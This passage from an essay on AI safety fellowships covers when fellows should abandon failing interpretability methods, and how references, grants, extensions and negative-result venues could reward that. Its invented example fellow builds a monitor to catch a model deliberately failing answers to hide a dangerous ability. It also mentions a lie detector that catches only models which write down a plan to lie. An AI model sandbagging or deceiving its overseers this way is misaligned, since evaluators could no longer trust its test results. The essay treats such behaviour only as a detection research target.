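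The agreement should also include a *positive control*, an easy task on which the method is known to work. If the method passes the control but fails the real test, the fellow has much less reason to worry that they used it badly. That kind of uncertainty was the most common reason scientists gave for keeping quiet about findings they had come to doubt.

### A ten-week plan in which the method fails

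Emil, an invented fellow, joins an SAE stream in MATS's ten-week autumn 2026 program (28 September to 4 December). He wants to know whether a monitor can tell when a model gives wrong answers on purpose, as it might to hide a dangerous ability during a safety test. For his proxy task, he tells an open model to fail on certain subjects. He then tries to distinguish its deliberate errors from its honest mistakes on subjects that were not in the training data.

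Emil and his mentor agree that the SAE classifier must beat the best simple method by at least three percentage points on 1,000 new answers. If it hasn't by the end of week three, they will stop the SAE work. They allow one fix, which is to train the SAE further on chat data.

| Week | Work | Invented result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Collect answers; try a prompted language model and a linear probe | Prompted model 71% accurate, probe 84% |
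| 2 | Run the positive control, recognizing the language of a text; build the SAE classifier | Control succeeds; SAE classifier 78% |
| 3 | Try the agreed repair; discuss the result with a mentor from another stream | SAE classifier 80%; SAE work stops on 16 October |
| 4 | Write a four-page account and release the data and code | Negative result complete |
| 5 | Submit a new research plan; borrow a model that another team has *trained* to fail | New test ready |
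| 6–8 | Check whether the probe detects deliberate failure or only the instruction to fail | Depends on the experiments |
| 9–10 | Write up the probe results and present the project | Draft paper and poster |

The test is large enough to support the decision. With 1,000 answers, the standard error of the difference between two classifiers this accurate is about 1.7 points, so an SAE classifier that was really three points better would almost never score four points worse on the test. With 100 answers, the standard error would be over five points, and Emil could not have ruled out bad luck.

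For this cohort, MATS offered a stipend of $5,000 a month and a computing budget of $8,000 a month, or at most $3,000 a week in total. Testing the SAE and writing up the result therefore costs up to $12,000, excluding housing and the mentor's time. If Emil had found the same failure at the end of week eight, the program would have spent up to $24,000, and he would have had two weeks left.

Ten weeks is still a short time to change methods. The plan works because Emil keeps his question and data, and he learned to train a probe in the first week. He couldn't have moved to biosecurity in week four and finished anything, and such a large move would probably also bring a larger pivot penalty. Even with a closely related method, he may need an extension to finish the second paper.

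The schedule could also slip. DeepMind's two-week target is ambitious even for an experienced team, and a newcomer could easily spend two weeks just collecting data. A mentor can reduce this risk by preparing the dataset before the fellow arrives. Smith and his co-authors accept that some kinds of research, such as developing new model architectures, need longer time limits. In streams with slow experiments, a clear failure may come too late for the fellow to try something else during the fellowship.

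### Whether early stopping ends good projects

A strict rule for stopping projects after a short test suits fellowship streams that try risky ideas, but it may do harm in streams where most projects work. Suppose a program uses a three-week test and stops 80% of the projects that would fail, but also 20% of those that would succeed if they continued. If 30 of every 100 projects would succeed, the program stops 56 bad projects and 6 good ones, so about one in ten of its decisions to stop is a mistake. If 70 would succeed, it stops 24 bad projects and 14 good ones, and more than a third of those decisions are mistakes.

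The value of a success matters too. In the first case, the rule ends about nine failures for every success, so it is still a bad rule if one success is worth more than nine times the work saved by ending one failure. A critic commenting on DeepMind's post made a similar point about scientific breakthroughs, arguing that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world. Another commenter replied that nearly all progress comes from smaller steps.

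Smith and his co-authors concede that undirected research may produce the most important insights, and they disagree among themselves about how much of it the team should do. They want some researchers to work that way, but believe that many persist too long with unproductive ideas. They also describe the deadline as a check-in, after which a researcher can continue or try another approach to the same problem. Researchers are therefore less likely to abandon a good idea because of the rule, but mentors can also more easily prolong work on a failing method.

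Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic has done well with a looser approach. Its members pick an interesting question or behavior and follow their curiosity until they understand it. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful for checking a result at the end but not particularly helpful along the way. DeepMind's team thinks this approach is justified for Lindsey's group but expects many other researchers to need stricter limits. A fellow on their first project probably needs such limits.

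A proxy task can also mislead. *Balancing Rigor and Utility* supports DeepMind's change of direction but warns that the more researchers optimize a proxy, the more likely it is to drift from the real goal. DeepMind's team acknowledges this with the example of a lie detector that catches only models that openly write down their plan to lie. Emil's probe has a similar weakness if it only detects the instruction to fail, so he spends weeks six to eight on that possibility.

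*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* raises the concern that success on proxy tasks will displace efforts to understand models. But a proxy task can test understanding directly. A fellow who thinks they know why a model behaves a certain way can predict how it will respond to a changed prompt, and then check.

### References that describe judgment

Mentors can also protect fellows by describing their research judgment in reference letters. Praise for results on SAEs loses value when SAEs do, but any employer who cares about research judgment would still find it useful to read that Emil chose a fair baseline and stopped when the evidence was clear. Writing this takes his mentor perhaps an hour, and the failed project gives them more to write about than an easy success would.

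Readers may still discount general praise in a recommendation letter, but an account of a particular decision is harder to inflate. Lance Fortnow, a theoretical computer scientist, notes that people in his field tend to write the most positive letter they can without lying, so readers have to work backward to the truth. In *How Will We Judge?* (2026), he adds that many letters now seem to be AI-generated, which makes them even harder to interpret.

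Employers and programs can ask referees to describe a time when a result went against the applicant's expectations and what the applicant did next. MATS already sends referees a form with its own questions instead of requesting a letter, and could add this one. Nobody has shown that the answers would predict good research.

A fellow whose mentor is personally invested in the failed method needs a reference from someone else. MATS's research managers meet most fellows and mentors every week to help with strategy and stalled projects. They know less about the technical work than the mentor does, but they could confirm how a fellow handled a failure.

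### Credit for negative results within a program

MATS and Anthropic publish figures on papers but not on negative results. Another proposal is that they also publish the number of projects that ended in a documented negative result. This would require little more than staff time to check the write-ups, and applicants could see how often projects fail. It should also raise *c*, the credit for reporting, at least among the program's own reviewers.

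The double-blind review for the MATS extension is a natural place to try results-blind review. In earlier cohorts, it covered a research plan or proposal and then a poster, according to MATS (2026). Reviewers could score the plan on whether the experiment would be informative whichever way it came out, then judge the poster's methods before seeing its results. A full registered report would take too long for a ten-week fellowship, but the program's own reviewers might manage a short version in a few days.

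Such credit could also reward weak attempts. A fellow could easily make a complicated method lose by training it badly, or get a quick result by picking a method that was certain to fail. Reviewers would have to insist on a positive control, a fair baseline and enough data, as in Emil's plan. They should also ask whether a success would have interested anyone, since we learn little when an idea that nobody believed in fails. If 40 fellows in a cohort each submitted a negative result that took half a day to check, the program would need 20 days of skilled reviewing.

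A negative result can earn less credit than a positive one and still change a fellow's decision about reporting it. Carla, the fellow whose finding would lower the value of her earlier papers by 1.8, stayed silent when the credit was 1.5. With a neutral mentor, any credit above 1.8 would make reporting worthwhile. A program can therefore give a careful failure much less credit than a successful paper, and fellows will still have good reason to try for success.

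### Changing streams during an extension

Funded extensions could give fellows the time that a ten-week program lacks, and MATS has recently accepted about 80% of the fellows who applied for one. But MATS presents the extension as a way to continue one's research and requires a mentor's endorsement, so a fellow who wants to leave a stream may depend on the mentor whose method they are abandoning. MATS could instead accept an endorsement from the new mentor or a research manager, and could reserve a few extension places for fellows who change streams. Some MATS fellows have switched mentors in the past, but MATS has not published how they fared.

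A guaranteed funding extension could make Dina, the hypothetical SAE researcher whose projects each take half a year, much more willing to switch methods, even if her opinion of SAEs stays the same. In the stay-or-switch calculation, with one year of funding, she should leave SAEs only if she gives them less than a 5% chance of keeping their support. A guaranteed six-month extension gives her time for a third project and raises that threshold to 30%. A 12-month extension raises it to 43%. The guarantee has to come before she decides, because she is less able to plan around an extension she might not get.

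The program would have to use some of its places and mentoring time for this. The new mentor would take on someone who may need a month or two to become productive, instead of a fellow who already knows the tools.

### A second mentor from another agenda

A second mentor who works on something else can give a fellow an outside opinion on whether a method is failing, and can write a reference that doesn't depend on the first mentor's reaction. Some projects in the Anthropic stream at MATS already have co-mentors, who may be as involved as the primary mentor, and the Alignment Research Center lets some fellows work with several mentors. But in both cases the mentors come from the same organization and may have similar reasons to believe in a method.

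If 120 fellows each met a mentor from another stream for half an hour a week, the meetings would take 600 hours of mentors' time over ten weeks. Scheduling only two meetings, one before the project starts and one at the agreed stopping point, would take less time. Two mentors can also give conflicting advice, which could waste time in a short program. Anthropic's stream reduces this problem by giving the primary mentor the main say over a project's milestones.

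The case for giving fellows a second mentor from another research agenda is based only on reasoning. Programs could cheaply gather some evidence by assigning such mentors to a random half of fellows, then comparing how many projects in each half changed direction and how many negative results each half made public.

### Testing the discount for distant experience

In summer 2026, MATS's relevance multiplier cut the research-skills part of an applicant's score by 40% if their experience was distant from the streams they applied to. This makes it harder to change methods between programs. MATS could test a smaller discount, such as the 15% it used for adjacent experience, on a random half of these applicants. It could then compare the people admitted because of the change with the rest of the cohort.

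MATS's overall mentor rating averages four scores: domain skill, research execution, AI safety knowledge and mission alignment. People who already know a subfield have an advantage in domain skill and probably in safety knowledge, so the research execution score would be a fairer measure than the overall rating of whether someone from a distant area can do the work.

One cohort would also be too small, because with 15 such fellows and 105 others, MATS could reliably detect only a difference of about 0.8 standard deviations or more. Three cohorts, which now take a year, would lower that to about 0.45. Finding 15 such fellows per cohort might be difficult. In the summer 2026 sample, mentors ranked 65 of the 480 empirical applicants they could consider. At that rate, about 110 more people with distant experience would have to reach the mentors to produce 15 whom at least one mentor wanted.

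MATS compared applications with later ratings and concluded that fine distinctions among the top fifth of applicants are largely guesswork. The experiment would replace some of those applicants with people of similar general ability from other areas, so it is unlikely to lower research quality much. Reviewers' scores for research independence looked more useful than most features in the two cohorts that had them, and researchers keep their independence when they change methods.

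### Grants for changing methods

Fellows who can't change direction within a program may be able to get a grant to do so afterward. Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition funding* supports people at any career stage, including those already in the field, and can cover independent study, graduate school and periods of exploration. BlueDot Impact's *Career Transition Grants* fund full-time career changes, and its Rapid Grants provide smaller amounts.

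The Long-Term Future Fund was once an obvious place for individuals to apply, because it considered small requests at any time and required no introduction. It had made more than 820 grants since 2017, averaging a little over $40,000, when it closed in 2026. In EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, the fund's departing head explains that many other funders had entered the field, that its managers wanted to do other work, and that some of the grants they liked best were legally complex, including grants to individuals. About $2.8 million of the remaining money was to go to existing applicants and similar projects, largely through a new platform, Lightcone Commons. About $0.9 million more was to start a successor, described in EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*.

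| Source | Size of grant | Time to a decision | Use for someone changing methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Applicant proposes a budget | Usually within six weeks | Study or exploration, including for people already in the field |
| BlueDot Career Transition Grants | $20,000–$200,000 | About two weeks | A full-time transition with regular reviews |
| BlueDot Rapid Grants | Up to $20,000 | No stated time | A short test of a new method |
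| Transformative AI Fund | Usually $10,000–$150,000 | No stated target yet | New projects and training for researchers |
| Lightcone Commons | First round of $15–25 million in total | Rounds about every three months | Early-stage projects, including those by individuals |

BlueDot's grants come closest to funding a change of method. BlueDot tells applicants that it expects plans to change, and it looks for people who can notice when an approach is failing. Recipients send weekly updates and meet a BlueDot adviser to decide whether to continue, change or narrow the plan. Their final report covers what they learned and how their plans changed, so they can admit that a method failed without breaking the terms of the grant. However, BlueDot can't send money to several countries, including India and China, and it hasn't published outcomes that would show whether recipients do better than the people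 it turned down.

These grants could fund a modest change. Three months at the MATS autumn stipend would cost $15,000, which is within the limit for a Rapid Grant but well above the average of about $3,200 implied by the totals for 1,359 awards in BlueDot's *Grants*. The average Career Transition Grant is about $63,000.

Quick decisions matter to someone whose funding is about to end. If Emil applied to Coefficient Giving at the start of week four, he could expect an answer around the start of week ten. BlueDot might answer by week six. Either timeline would leave him time to arrange his next step, but only if he had recognized the failure early.

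Coefficient Giving also allows recipients to change their plans. One example it gives is Bryce Cai, who had planned to spend his grant on introductory projects in interpretability and other areas of AI safety. When the biosecurity organization SecureBio offered him an internship, he dropped that plan with the funder's support and later got a full-time job there. Cai estimates that his move into AI safety would otherwise have taken several months longer. Funders choose successful recipients for their websites, so his example shows that a change of plan can succeed but not how often one does.

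The Transformative AI Fund is a less certain option. EA Funds calls its approach "tolerant of failure" and accepts applications from individuals. But it says it started the fund because the field already has many ways to train people and too few new organizations. A fellow who wants three months to learn another technique can apply, but someone starting an organization fits the fund's purpose better.

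Lightcone Commons may also reduce applicants' dependence on a single evaluator's opinion. Several evaluators rank the proposals separately, and each funder chooses how much weight to give each evaluator. An applicant therefore has a chance even if one influential evaluator dislikes their new method. But the field is small, so the evaluators may know one another and hold the same opinions.

### Places to publish a negative result

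A fellow can post a negative result online immediately, but a peer-reviewed publication may count for more with employers. Several machine learning venues now accept such work. I Can't Believe It's Not Better, an initiative that promotes negative results, invited papers on problems in developing, aligning and evaluating language models for its workshop at ICLR 2026. According to its *Reviewer Guidelines*, the workshop accepted papers of up to four pages, or two pages for a "tiny" paper, and asked reviewers to nominate candidates for an award for the most surprising negative result. Emil could write a paper of that length in week four.

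The Workshop on Insights from Negative Results in NLP (natural language processing) also takes four-page papers. In 2026, its organizers planned to ask authors to name the work that reported the original positive result, so they could arrange joint discussions. A newcomer might gain a useful contact or even a collaborator this way. But they might also have to criticize a senior researcher's method in front of that person, so it would help to have their mentor as a co-author.

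A fellow who tries and fails to reproduce a published result can now submit the work to one of the field's largest conferences. NeurIPS made the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge an official track in 2026 as an experiment, and accepted papers are presented alongside those from other tracks (*Call for Reproducibility Papers*). A paper in this track should bring more credit than a workshop paper.

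Organizers and reviewers do most of the work for these venues, and the fellow needs a week or two to write the paper. Annual deadlines are less convenient, since the language-processing workshop's was 1 June 2026 and a fellow finishing in December would have to wait months for the next one. Nobody appears to have measured whether papers at these venues help their authors get jobs. Employers and programs influence whether they do more than the organizers can, because a prize for a negative result does little to help a fellow if the next selection committee ignores it.

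### Judging researchers on fewer papers

Hiring committees can make it easier for researchers to change methods by reading a few papers closely instead of counting them. A group of theoretical computer scientists proposed this kind of review in 2026, after AI had made it much easier to produce papers. Fortnow reports that the group wants committees to consider at most three works from July 2026 onward, chosen by the candidate, along with any number of earlier ones. It also wants committees to test candidates' understanding of those works more thoroughly, for example in a blackboard talk.

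A similar practice already exists in parts of Europe. Huiberts writes in *The New Hiring/Job Search Meta* that every hiring committee she has served on asked applicants for three papers, although only one or two of the jobs she applied for asked for this. German and Dutch research funders also limit the number of publications they consider. These examples show that the rule is workable, but not that it improves hiring. When Fortnow was a department chair, he asked candidates to submit a single paper and wasn't sure that his colleagues always read it.

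The limit would reduce the reward for staying with a method just to produce more papers. It would also help researchers who have already changed methods. A researcher with five SAE papers, one on probes and one on a dataset has a concentration index *H* of 0.55 for the whole list, but 0.33 for a selection with one paper of each kind. They can also leave out their weakest SAE papers, and a productive year on a new method can replace much of what they lose.

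Most fellows have too few papers to benefit from choosing which ones to submit. Someone with two papers, both on SAEs, would submit both. The test of understanding matters more for these fellows, because a committee can ask them why the method failed and what they would try next. An alignment team could ask the same questions in an hour-long interview. Emil would have a good deal to talk about, including the baseline he ran in the first week and his reasons for stopping in the third.
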